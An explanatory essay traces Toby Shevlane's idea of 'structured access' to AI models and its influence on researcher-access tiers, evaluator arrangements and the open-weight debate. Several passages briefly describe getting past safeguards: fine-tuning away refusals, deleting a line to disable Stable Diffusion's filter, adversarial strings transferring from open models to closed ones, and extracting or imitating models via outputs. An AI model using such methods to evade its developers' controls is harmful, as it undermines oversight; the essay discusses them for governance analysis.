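# How Toby Shevlane's idea of structured access influenced AI governance

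## What did Shevlane mean by structured access?

Structured access is a way of releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system: the developer keeps the system and lets other people use it through a controlled interface. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the approach in *Structured access* (2022), a chapter for the Oxford Handbook on AI Governance. Companies were already working this way, most visibly OpenAI with its language model GPT-3, and Shevlane supplied a definition and an argument for the practice. The term has since spread to research on how outsiders test AI models, the dispute over open release and government policy, though not always in Shevlane's sense.

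### Publishing a model or keeping it

A trained AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, and this may add an ability or remove a safeguard. A developer who puts the weights online for anyone to download has released an open-weight model (many authors write "open source") and cannot recall it. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer an application programming interface (API), through which a user's software sends requests to the model and receives its outputs.

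AI researchers published their work by default. *The artefacts of intelligence* (Shevlane, 2023), a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, traced this habit to ordinary scientific practice. The best description of a model is the model itself, so researchers who want others to check their results upload it. Shevlane wrote that AI systems therefore leave the laboratory "initially treated as scientific knowledge objects rather than hazardous machines".

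*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary of the chapter for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) blog, described a dilemma for AI developers. Releasing a model openly lets researchers study it and users benefit from it, but a model with many uses will often have harmful ones, and the company gives up a commercial advantage. For these reasons, many of the most capable models of the preceding year had stayed entirely inside the companies that built them. But keeping a model private prevents outsiders from studying it to find its faults and from benefiting from it. Shevlane proposed structured access as a way to get most of the benefits of both approaches.

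### The debate on publication norms

The debate about what AI researchers should publish had intensified in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, but withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. People in the field called this topic "publication norms".

Shevlane had already contributed to that debate with *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which examined whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that advocates of openness had borrowed their reasoning from computer security, where disclosing a flaw usually helps because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates then deliver it to everyone. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model designed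 to generate fake news so that others could learn to counter it, defended publication on similar grounds. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that publishing AI research would generally favour defence in the same way. But the options they considered were all forms of disclosure. Researchers could choose how much to publish (insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks, easy-to-use tools) or share some material only with other scientists.

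The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, listed similar options for risky papers: redact parts, release in stages, or restrict the code to vetted people. It also noted that in AI there is often no clear line between sharing research and deploying a product, and left most of the discussion of product deployment for later work.

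Shevlane argued in his chapter that controlling the flow of information has limits, because AI software is a tool as well as information, and people can use a tool without possessing it or knowing how it works. A bank's customers, for example, use its computers without ever receiving a copy of its software. Thinking of a model as a tool changes a developer's decision about release. With disclosure, the developer decides how much to hand over and when, and cannot undo any step. If it provides access through an interface instead, it has a continuing relationship with users, and can give different people different permissions and change them later.

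### Two kinds of control

Under structured access, a developer offers a controlled interaction with an AI system that limits harmful use, and stops users from removing those limits by modifying or reproducing the system. Shevlane called the measures that limit harmful use "use controls" and the measures that stop users from removing the limits "modification and reproduction controls".

Use controls determine who may use a system, for what, and with which of its capabilities. Some are built into the software, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs or a cap on request length. Others are procedures that people carry out, such as checking applicants, reviewing proposed products, and closing the accounts of users who break the rules. Modification and reproduction controls protect these use controls. The most important is to withhold the weights from users, but a developer may also have to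 restrict fine-tuning and watch for customers who collect a model's answers in bulk to train an imitation of it.

Use controls do not last long once users have a model's weights. Users can delete a filter shipped with the model, and they can fine-tune away refusals that the developer trained into it. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that a malicious user with the weights can often remove the safeguards. Its comment does not mention Shevlane or his term, and OpenAI traced its reasoning to its own 2020 decision about GPT-3. A leak has the same effect as a deliberate release. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), they leaked 12 days after the service opened. After that, the service's limits applied only to people who chose to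 keep using it.

Shevlane posted the chapter on 13 January 2022 as "Structured access to AI capabilities" and retitled it "Structured access: an emerging paradigm for safe AI deployment" when he revised it on 11 April. The earlier version used the term "structured capability access", or SCA. Krueger (2022) still used that abbreviation in June in *Structured access to AI capabilities*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The new term did not change the substance of the proposal, but it is broader. "Capability access" suggests a customer who wants the model to do something, while "structured access" can also describe a scientist who wants to look inside it.

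### Why the cloud

The definition doesn't require a model to run on the developer's servers. A company could sell software that runs on the user's own machine, with built-in restrictions that it tries to make hard to remove. Shevlane thought this was much weaker than keeping the model on the developer's servers. The user has a complete copy and unlimited time to take it apart, and the developer has no way of knowing what happens to it.

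With a cloud service, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor requests and withdraw access from users who misuse the model. It can also set rate limits, which cap how many requests a user may send in a given time. These hamper people who want to produce spam in volume and slow down those trying to collect enough outputs to build a copy of the model. Users also have no copy of the model to alter. In the GovAI post, Shevlane connected these advantages to the "Collingridge dilemma", the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that discovers serious harm from a hosted model can restrict what the model does or switch it off, which is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

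There is some evidence that monitoring and revocation work in practice. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI reported that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI sells access through an API, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning seems right, although monitoring has limits. In a forum thread on *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, one commenter pointed out that thorough monitoring might take a great deal of labour, and that people with a forbidden purpose have every reason to disguise it. The reply was that automation could do much of the work, though queries and outputs will not always reveal a user's purpose.

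Structured access also restricts users. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it was preparing its first open language model since GPT-2. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, cited demand for custom fine-tuning, for models that run on a customer's own premises and for full control over data (quoted in Willison, 2025). Cloud deployment also leaves the developer with a great deal of power, an objection Shevlane discussed in the chapter.

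### GPT-3

Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's API, which the company announced on 11 June 2020 (OpenAI, 2020), a year and a half before he put the term forward. He was therefore naming and systematising an existing practice. OpenAI gave three reasons at the time for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used them anyway. And since nobody could foresee every use, it felt "inherently safer" to begin with an API and broaden access over time than to publish something whose terms could never change.

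Only the last of these reasons is about safety, and it is close to Shevlane's own argument. The controls also match his categories. OpenAI kept the weights. Customers had to apply for access, and OpenAI at first admitted them to a private beta. Their apps had to pass a review before going live, in which OpenAI asked who the end users were, how open-ended the app was and how its makers would deal with misuse. OpenAI cut off uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and Shevlane noted that its rules also excluded targeted political advertising.

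Shevlane also used GPT-3 to show how a developer might offer one capability of a general model and hold back the rest. His example is a prompt template that confines the model to mathematics questions. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so a person who can send it any text can have it attempt nearly anything. Suppose a company builds a mathematics helper on top of it. The company writes a fixed passage, perhaps an instruction followed by a few worked problems, with a gap at the end. When the user types a question, the company's software inserts it into the gap and sends the whole text to GPT-3. The most natural continuation is now an answer to a mathematics problem. The user cannot edit the passage or reach the model any other way.

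This template is a use control made of a few lines of text. It would be useless if users had the weights, because they could skip it and prompt the model directly. Even behind an API it is a fairly weak limit, since a cleverly worded "question" may get the model to leave its subject. OpenAI's review therefore helps by also constraining the company that built the helper, not only the person using it. In its announcement, OpenAI listed "topicality limitations" among the measures that make an application safer, and singled out applications that accept arbitrary prompts as especially open to misuse.

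### GPT-2 and DialoGPT

Shevlane contrasted GPT-3 with two earlier releases whose developers were also worried about harm. He classed both as selective disclosure because the developers withheld some information but had no control over how people used the rest.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, starting with a version with 124 million parameters (roughly, the number of weights) in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). The pauses gave OpenAI time to study the smaller models before it released larger ones, and gave everyone else time to adapt. But they only delayed access, and not for long, since two master's students at Brown University built and published a similar model before OpenAI had finished.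 OpenAI also couldn't control a version once it was public. One part of the release resembled structured access. While the larger models were still private, OpenAI let four research institutions study them, either under a legal agreement or through what Solaiman and colleagues call a "secure sampling interface", which let a partner generate text from a model that stayed with OpenAI.

DialoGPT is the odder case because its developers released the model's weights, which were expensive to produce, but withheld code that anyone could write. Microsoft researchers trained this conversational model on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, explained in a footnote that they could not release the generation code "owing to occasional toxic outputs" (Shevlane's version has "often"). Generation code, or a decoder, turns the model's probabilities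 for the next word into sentences. Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), the project's web page, links to several decoders by other people, one of them a ten-line script. Zhang and colleagues also ran an invitation-only demonstration with toxicity controls, which was a small instance of structured access, but anyone could avoid those controls by using the public weights.

### What he left to be built

Shevlane regarded the GPT-3 API as an early and fairly crude example of structured access. In its basic form, it took in text and returned text, which suits customers better than scientists. He wanted outside researchers to get deeper access without the developer releasing the weights.

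One example was indirect fine-tuning, where the researcher supplies the training data, the developer runs the training, and the researcher then queries the altered model. Shevlane writes in the chapter that OpenAI "plans to allow" this for GPT-3, but in the GovAI post he writes that users can already do it.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is harder to arrange from a distance. In the post, Shevlane suggested that researchers could submit code to be run on the model and receive only the results, much as some medical researchers analyse health records they are not allowed to see. He noted that OpenMined, a community that builds privacy tools, was already working on the infrastructure. He also proposed special logins that would give researchers more access than commercial users get, and access to earlier versions of a model saved during training, so that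 outsiders could follow how its abilities developed. With all of these proposals, the more of a model's workings a developer exposes, the easier the model may become to steal. Shevlane left this as an open research problem.

Many developers would not bother to build such tools if each had to make its own. Shevlane therefore imagined a "GitHub for structured access", after the website where programmers share code. Any developer could use this common platform to offer controlled use of a model about as easily as it could now publish one.

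He was also uneasy about who sets the rules, since OpenAI alone decided what GPT-3 could be used for. In the post, Shevlane suggested that a company might hand such decisions to a trusted and neutral third party, and that governments might eventually forbid certain applications. He also thought governments could require developers of models deployed at scale to let outsiders study them, a rule that would bind developers as well as users.

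## How much access do outside researchers and evaluators need?

Shevlane defined structured access by what it prevents users from doing. He also wanted it to give scientists a better view of private models, but only sketched how. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what access those scientists would need. By then OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 were available only through chatbots and APIs, so few outsiders could study the most capable models in any depth. Bucknall and Trager quoted Shevlane's definition and thanked him for his guidance, so his influence on their paper is well documented.

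Bucknall and Trager presented structured access as a way to provide "minimal sufficient access", the least access to a model that lets a researcher do a given task. This shifted the meaning of the term, because they expected an interface to let researchers finish their work as well as prevent harm. An interface could therefore fail by being too restrictive.

### Five kinds of access

Bucknall and Trager sorted access to language models into five categories. The most basic is sampling, which means sending a model prompts and collecting its outputs, usually many times over with a program. It may also include access to the probability the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The second is fine-tuning. One researcher they interviewed wanted to compare fine-tuning on example answers with fine-tuning on human feedback, but OpenAI's API allowed only the first.

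Inspecting means looking at the model's internals. A researcher might record a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a feature of the text from them. Modifying means changing the internals while the model runs. In an ablation, for example, a researcher sets one part of the model to zero and checks which abilities get worse. The last category, which Bucknall and Trager called "meta", covers supporting information and materials, such as the training data or a family of models that differ only in size.

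Researchers don't always need to see a model's internal values to work with them. They can run an ablation without knowing the original values, or train a probe without viewing the activations. This makes it easier for a developer to return only the results, as Shevlane suggested.

In August 2023, commercial APIs offered little of this access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers sample from their models, but only OpenAI showed token probabilities (for the five most likely tokens) and offered fine-tuning as standard (for its base GPT-3 models). None of them let customers inspect or modify a model's internals.

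### What researchers were using

To find out which kinds of access researchers relied on, Bucknall and Trager collected papers in April 2023. They started with safety papers that five organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture) had published since 2020, added papers that cited these, and filtered both groups for relevance. This left 66 papers, 30 from the five organisations and 36 from the citing papers. They then recorded how each team had accessed the models it studied. "Internal" in the table means that the researchers or their organisation had built the model.

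| Research area | Internal | Open-weight | API | Mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as users want) | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation (measuring abilities and safety) | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness (coping with attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| All papers | 32 | 22 | 6 | 6 | 66 |

None of the 19 alignment papers used an API, while 5 of the 15 evaluation papers used only an API. Much of this difference probably arose because almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, which APIs barely offered, whereas many evaluations need only prompts and answers.

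The sample can't show how common each kind of access is across safety research. Three of the five organisations the search started from are major developers, so it was bound to find many papers on internal models. Company researchers wrote 26 of the 32 it found. Of the 18 papers by academics, 10 used open-weight models and 5 used an API. Bucknall and Trager also excluded social science, which removed most work on AI's effects on society. Published papers also don't show which projects researchers gave up for lack of access.

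The 12 interviews help with this last problem. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access was a major factor in which projects they pursued. One wanted to know how models handle statements such as "let X denote sunflowers". The largest commercial models handled these easily, but outsiders couldn't examine their internals, and the open-weight models they could examine struggled.

Others lacked information. Bucknall and Trager cite a writer known as janus, who published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour on the assumption that the developer had trained it with human feedback. Janus later learned from several sources that the developer had not done so, which made the explanation irrelevant. Twelve people are too few to measure how widespread such problems were, but the cases show that a lack of access can stop a project or undermine its conclusions.

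### The research API

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" with more functions than the commercial one. Researchers could see which model they were using, how the developer had trained it, and its token probabilities. They could also choose different sampling methods, fine-tune models, and compare members of a model family. Developers would keep old model versions available so that others could repeat an experiment.

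They left out inspecting and modifying model internals, which they considered too sensitive while the methods that depend on this access were still immature. But interpretability researchers need this access, and one interviewee said they would "need everything". The interviewees disagreed about whether an API could ever serve these researchers. One thought researchers could map where a model processes certain information without seeing the underlying numbers. Another said even this would reveal the number and size of the model's components.

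Bucknall and Trager proposed tiers of access based on trust. A developer would reserve the most sensitive functions for the researchers it trusted most, perhaps after they had signed confidentiality agreements, and even these researchers would get only the access their project required. A board independent of the developer's own research could decide individual cases. Bucknall and Trager acknowledged that it is hard to decide who belongs in which tier and what counts as research.

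They also conceded that no arrangement fully prevents leakage. A competitor can train an imitation of a model from sampled outputs alone, and someone with extensive access to its activations can approximate its weights. Even knowing a model's size may encourage others to build one as large. Confidentiality agreements reduce the risk but may stop researchers from publishing results that depend on confidential information.

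In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues strengthened this concern by showing that token probabilities returned by an API can reveal details of a model's architecture. Token probabilities are one of the features Bucknall and Trager had recommended.

### Is querying a model enough?

Bucknall and Trager found that sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time. Stephen Casper and colleagues, including Bucknall, argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that sampling is not enough for an audit.

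These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. An evaluator can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do so once, but can't prove that it is unable to, however many attempts fail. Suppose a model gives a particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries, on average. An evaluator who can only sample needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the API can report the probability of each token in a text the evaluator supplies, the evaluator can submit the forbidden answer and multiply its token probabilities to calculate how likely it is, although only for that exact wording.

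Casper and colleagues also pointed out that black-box testers can try only a small share of possible inputs, and that their choice of inputs biases the result. Testers may also be wrong about why a model behaved as it did. The paper therefore called for auditors to have white-box access, including weights, activations and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would affect a chosen result). It also called for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents about how the company trained, tested and deployed the model. To limit leaks, a company could keep the weights on its servers and offer white-box tools through an API, or invite auditors to work on its premises.

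The technical case for white-box access is strong, but most of the evidence comes from open-weight models. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators still had not tried white-box access on closed models.

### Who decides

Better tools do little for researchers if developers refuse them access. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report by the firm AWO with support from the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined access at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. They concluded that the developers were acting as gatekeepers, choosing who could test a model before release and often favouring the risks they already worried about. OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 were mostly English-speaking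 academics from the United States, Canada and Britain.

Researchers could also lose access abruptly, because probing a model's safeguards looks much like trying to misuse it. Midjourney, for example, closed the accounts of researchers who were testing whether it would reproduce copyrighted material. The monitoring and account closures that Shevlane counted among the advantages of structured access can therefore obstruct the research he wanted it to support.

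Harrington and Vermeulen took the features of their research API from Bucknall and Trager. But they used "structured access" to mean a whole programme of vetting and accreditation, which might give researchers internal documents or a terminal on the company's premises as well as an API. They also warned that a special interface might give researchers a slightly different model from the one the company sells, so anyone testing a deployed product should use the public version.

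Their main proposal was for an independent body to choose researchers and authorise access. This extended Shevlane's idea of a neutral third party to research access. Harrington and Vermeulen discussed two ways to do it. Under one, a review board recommends projects and the developer makes the final decision. The other follows the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from large online platforms and allows the platforms to refuse only on narrow grounds, such as a serious security risk. Only the second would take the final decision away from the developer, and it would need legislation.

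### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues tried to give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary. They cite Shevlane, as well as Bucknall and Trager, and describe structured access as a way to expand access while protecting against misuse. They focus on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. Their "taxonomy of structured access" covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them and how long they have, which extends the term to documents and deadlines.

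They combined these into three levels and matched each to a phrase in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that involves.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | Matching phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; the option to turn safety filters off | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards; at least 20 business days | "best practice" |
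| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities and the responses of safety filters | AL1, plus a detailed account of how the company ran its tests; at least 20 business days | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 (white-box) | AL2, plus full access to activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | AL2, plus full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | "more innovative" |

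Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a decision to release depends on the results. The parts of each level also affect one another. Evaluators with only a few days can't make much use of a large set of documents. Token probabilities can partly make up for a short test because they give a precise estimate from fewer samples.

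Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the match with the EU code is an interpretation. For AL1, they relied partly on what companies already did and partly on inference. For example, the code asks for access to versions with the fewest safeguards when outsiders monitor a model after release, and they reasoned that evaluators should have the same access before release. They based AL2 on functions that companies had offered on various occasions, and placed in AL3 what they believed no company had yet provided.

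At least on time, AL1 is more demanding than the label "best practice" suggests. The code uses that phrase for accepted practice among developers, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, well below the AL1 minimum.

### Security

Developers had long cited leakage as a reason to restrict access, but nobody had mapped the risks of outside evaluation in much detail. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out to do so in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts, including Trager, Harrington and Vermeulen. Google, which has an interest in the subject, supported the project.

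Hurel and colleagues identified seven kinds of risk. An attacker might steal a model, learn enough to reconstruct it, tamper with it, or bypass its safeguards. Someone might expose information by accident, lose control of login details, or keep access after an evaluation has ended. The risks don't simply increase from AL1 to AL3, since an attacker with only black-box access can train a copy on a model's answers. The report therefore recommends matching protections to each type of access, using familiar security principles such as setting time limits and giving people only the permissions they need.

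The report's most relevant example is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model's weights to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak supports Shevlane's advice to keep weights on the developer's servers, but it is weaker evidence that evaluators who work through an interface are dangerous. Most of the report's other examples do not involve evaluation, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

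The RUSI version keeps the three access levels from Charnock and colleagues but changes their contents. It moves the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning from AL1 to AL2. Its AL3 includes full access to the weights, whereas the original AL3 lists activations and gradients, which a developer could provide through an API. Within four months, a company offering "AL3" could have meant two quite different kinds of access.

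### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators gained much closer access in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

METR was also reviewing Anthropic's own account of its risks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists unpublished evidence from an earlier round of that work, including five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions rest on such material, so readers know when they have to take METR's word.

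On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

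Anthropic's arrangement departs from the idea of minimal sufficient access. Bucknall and Trager wanted developers to work out the least access each project needed, even for the researchers they trusted most, whereas Anthropic gave broad access to a few people. Anthropic's arrangement is also hard to place on the scale from AL1 to AL3, because "similar to an employee's" describes a person's status and doesn't specify which functions of the model that person can use. OpenAI's agreed scopes are closer to the earlier proposals.

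Both companies chose their own evaluators, including METR in each case, whereas Harrington and Vermeulen had asked for independent selection. Both arrangements resemble structured access, but no link has been documented so far, and it is unclear whether either company drew on Shevlane or the research that followed him. Anthropic's comparison is to banking supervision.

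## Can controlled access replace open release?

Open release reaches people whom no access programme will vet: researchers without connections, small companies, and anyone who would rather not depend on a large company. If controlled access is to replace open release, these people need something in return. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, including Bucknall, tried to work out what that could be in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 GovAI report. They use Shevlane's term "structured access", rely on his earlier work with Dafoe and thank him for comments.

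They thought openness had done more good than harm so far, and did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish. They argued only that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially".

### Why some models might be too risky to open

Like Shevlane, Seger and colleagues stressed that a developer can't recall published weights. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. Users of ordinary software usually want updates because updates protect them. But a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so people who misuse that ability have good reason to keep the old version.

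Removing a safeguard can take very little work. Deleting a single line of code, for example, disabled Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the method also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

The high cost of training offers little protection, because the developer has already paid it. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but no more than 6 cents to run on a 750-word prompt.

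The choice between controlled access and open release matters mainly for models that can do serious harm. Seger and colleagues worried about models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They recommended that developers test for such abilities before release, account for abilities that fine-tuning might add, and keep a model closed if the risks outweigh the benefits. A model might become safe to open once society has better defences.

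### Three benefits and their substitutes

Seger and colleagues credited openness with letting outsiders evaluate a model, speeding up progress and spreading control over AI. They then looked for less risky ways to get each of these benefits. Only some of their substitutes are structured access in Shevlane's sense, where the developer keeps the weights.

| Benefit | Where openness helps most | Substitutes that use structured access | Other remedies |
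|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Complex safety problems | Research APIs; staged release through an API; red teams and bounty hunters who query the model | Downloads for vetted auditors |
| Faster progress | New applications | Reviewed plugins; research APIs | Downloads for vetted partners; prizes and company funding for safety research |
| Distributed control | Taking part in AI development | None | Citizens' assemblies; democratic oversight boards; regulation |

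Structured access comes closest to replacing open release when outsiders evaluate a model. A developer can fix simple bugs itself, but a capable model may have unexpected abilities that appear only after a clever prompt or further training, so it helps if many people experiment with it. A research API with fine-tuning would allow much of this experimentation.

Hosting a model can also serve as a trial for open release. If a developer offers larger and larger versions through an API and has to keep adding safeguards to stop misuse, people would probably misuse the open model, since they could remove those safeguards. Companies that control access could still choose friendly evaluators, so Seger and colleagues, and later Harrington and Vermeulen, suggested that an outside body should decide on researchers' access.

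Controlled access is a less complete substitute for open release when the goal is faster progress. Openness helps most with finding new uses, because thousands of developers can adapt a model to their own needs. Plugins, which connect a hosted model to other services, allow some of this adaptation, and the model's developer or an auditor can review each one first. But a plugin doesn't let its maker change the model itself. Seger and colleagues thought openness contributed less to advancing the frontier of AI, which takes money and computing power that few outsiders have.

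Open release is harder to replace for safety research. More than half of the academic papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample used open-weight models, and Seger and colleagues conceded that interpretability research needs full or nearly full access. They argued that the field's methods were not yet mature enough to run on the largest models, but this argument weakens as the methods improve.

For the third benefit, distributed control, they proposed citizens' assemblies to advise on difficult decisions, oversight boards that the public helps to choose, and regulation. One suggestion was that a trust controlled by a representative sample of the public should hold a "golden share", which could outvote all of a company's other shares. They offered no form of structured access for this benefit, and an interface alone does not replace it.

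### Freedom and power

Shevlane anticipated this problem in *Structured access*, acknowledging that the approach seems to centralise power in developers, who may have a commercial interest in their decisions and may not have to answer for them. He replied in part that structured access can be part of a wider system of governance. Governments or independent civil society bodies could decide who may use which AI capabilities and leave developers to apply the rules, just as shops apply government bans on selling alcohol to children.

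He also argued that open release does not distribute power in the way its supporters assume. He borrowed the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom, which lets people do something themselves, and a power, which lets them change what others may do. Publishing a model's weights gives each user a freedom to use the model but gives nobody a power over how others use it. If everyone in a town can download a face-recognition system, for example, each resident can identify strangers, but the download gives them no say over who identifies them.

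"Democratisation" can mean that many people are able to use a technology, or that its users can jointly influence how developers design and deploy it. The second meaning is closer to the political one. Shevlane pointed out that these goals can conflict. Publishing a model's weights gives wide access to it, but makes it much harder for any community to enforce a joint decision about its use.

Shevlane did not think that equal access to AI would benefit everyone equally. Making handcuffs widely available would not give everyone the power to make arrests, because the police have legal authority that other people lack. AI may similarly favour those who already have authority, data or money. An employee, for example, can't simply start using a surveillance system on the boss. Shevlane suggested that structured access could even restrain the powerful, if developers denied AI to governments that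 wanted it for political repression.

The distinction between freedom and power is sound, but it shows only that open release fails to give people a collective say, not that structured access provides one. Shevlane himself wrote that the only way to distribute the developer's power is to embed structured access in a wider governance framework. As long as companies make the access decisions, users have neither the freedom of open weights nor any power over how others use the model.

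That freedom also offers some protection against the company, since a business that can run an open model can leave a supplier that raises its prices or changes its rules. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warned of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a few firms. The handcuffs analogy doesn't address this worry. It fits surveillance, which requires authority over other people, much better than writing software or analysing documents, where a model is useful to almost anyone.

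Open release may not weaken the large companies much either. Seger and colleagues noted that when a company publishes a model, it can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

### Availability and usable access

Even the simpler kind of democratisation, in which many people can use a model, requires more than making the model available to download. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, meaning that a developer has released a component, from access, meaning that people can use it. Access depends on whether people have the hardware and money ("resourcing") and the skills and tools ("usability"), and on whether the model does what they need, for example in their own language ("utility").

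They estimated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware required at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips, or $300,000 at the model's original precision, plus the cost of servers. Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A researcher with a small budget might therefore find the closed model more accessible.

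The comparison is closer than it looks, because other companies host open models and charge by use, and some small models run on a personal computer. Unlike API users, people who run a model themselves can also keep sensitive data on their own machines and be sure that the model won't change without notice.

Solaiman and colleagues use "structured access" to mean a type of independent scrutiny of closed systems, and list it alongside audits. Shevlane's meaning is broader and covers ordinary customers as well as researchers.

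### The July 2026 letter

The dispute became much more public in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that it had 235 signatories by early August, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI.

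The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban, arguing that closed models can also be breached or misused, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. These are good arguments against banning open weights altogether, but Seger and colleagues had not proposed that. The signatories did not discuss what a developer should do with a model that proves dangerous in testing.

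They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful extraction from closed models. Shevlane's reproduction controls are meant to stop this kind of copying.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, but he disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building a defence would take years. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This resembles what Seger and colleagues had recommended, though there is no documented link between the two proposals. Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories profit from open ones, so both sides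 had a commercial interest.

### Does revocation still work?

A week after the letter, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, one of the signatories, questioned whether control through an API achieves much. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, argued that a company can revoke access only under its contracts with customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. They can use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), which are mostly outside the US government's reach.

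Krikorian was answering Amodei. Like the letter's signatories and the AI Frontiers commentary, he opposed restrictions on open models in general and did not mention Shevlane or GovAI. His objection still applies to Shevlane's proposal, which relies heavily on revocation.

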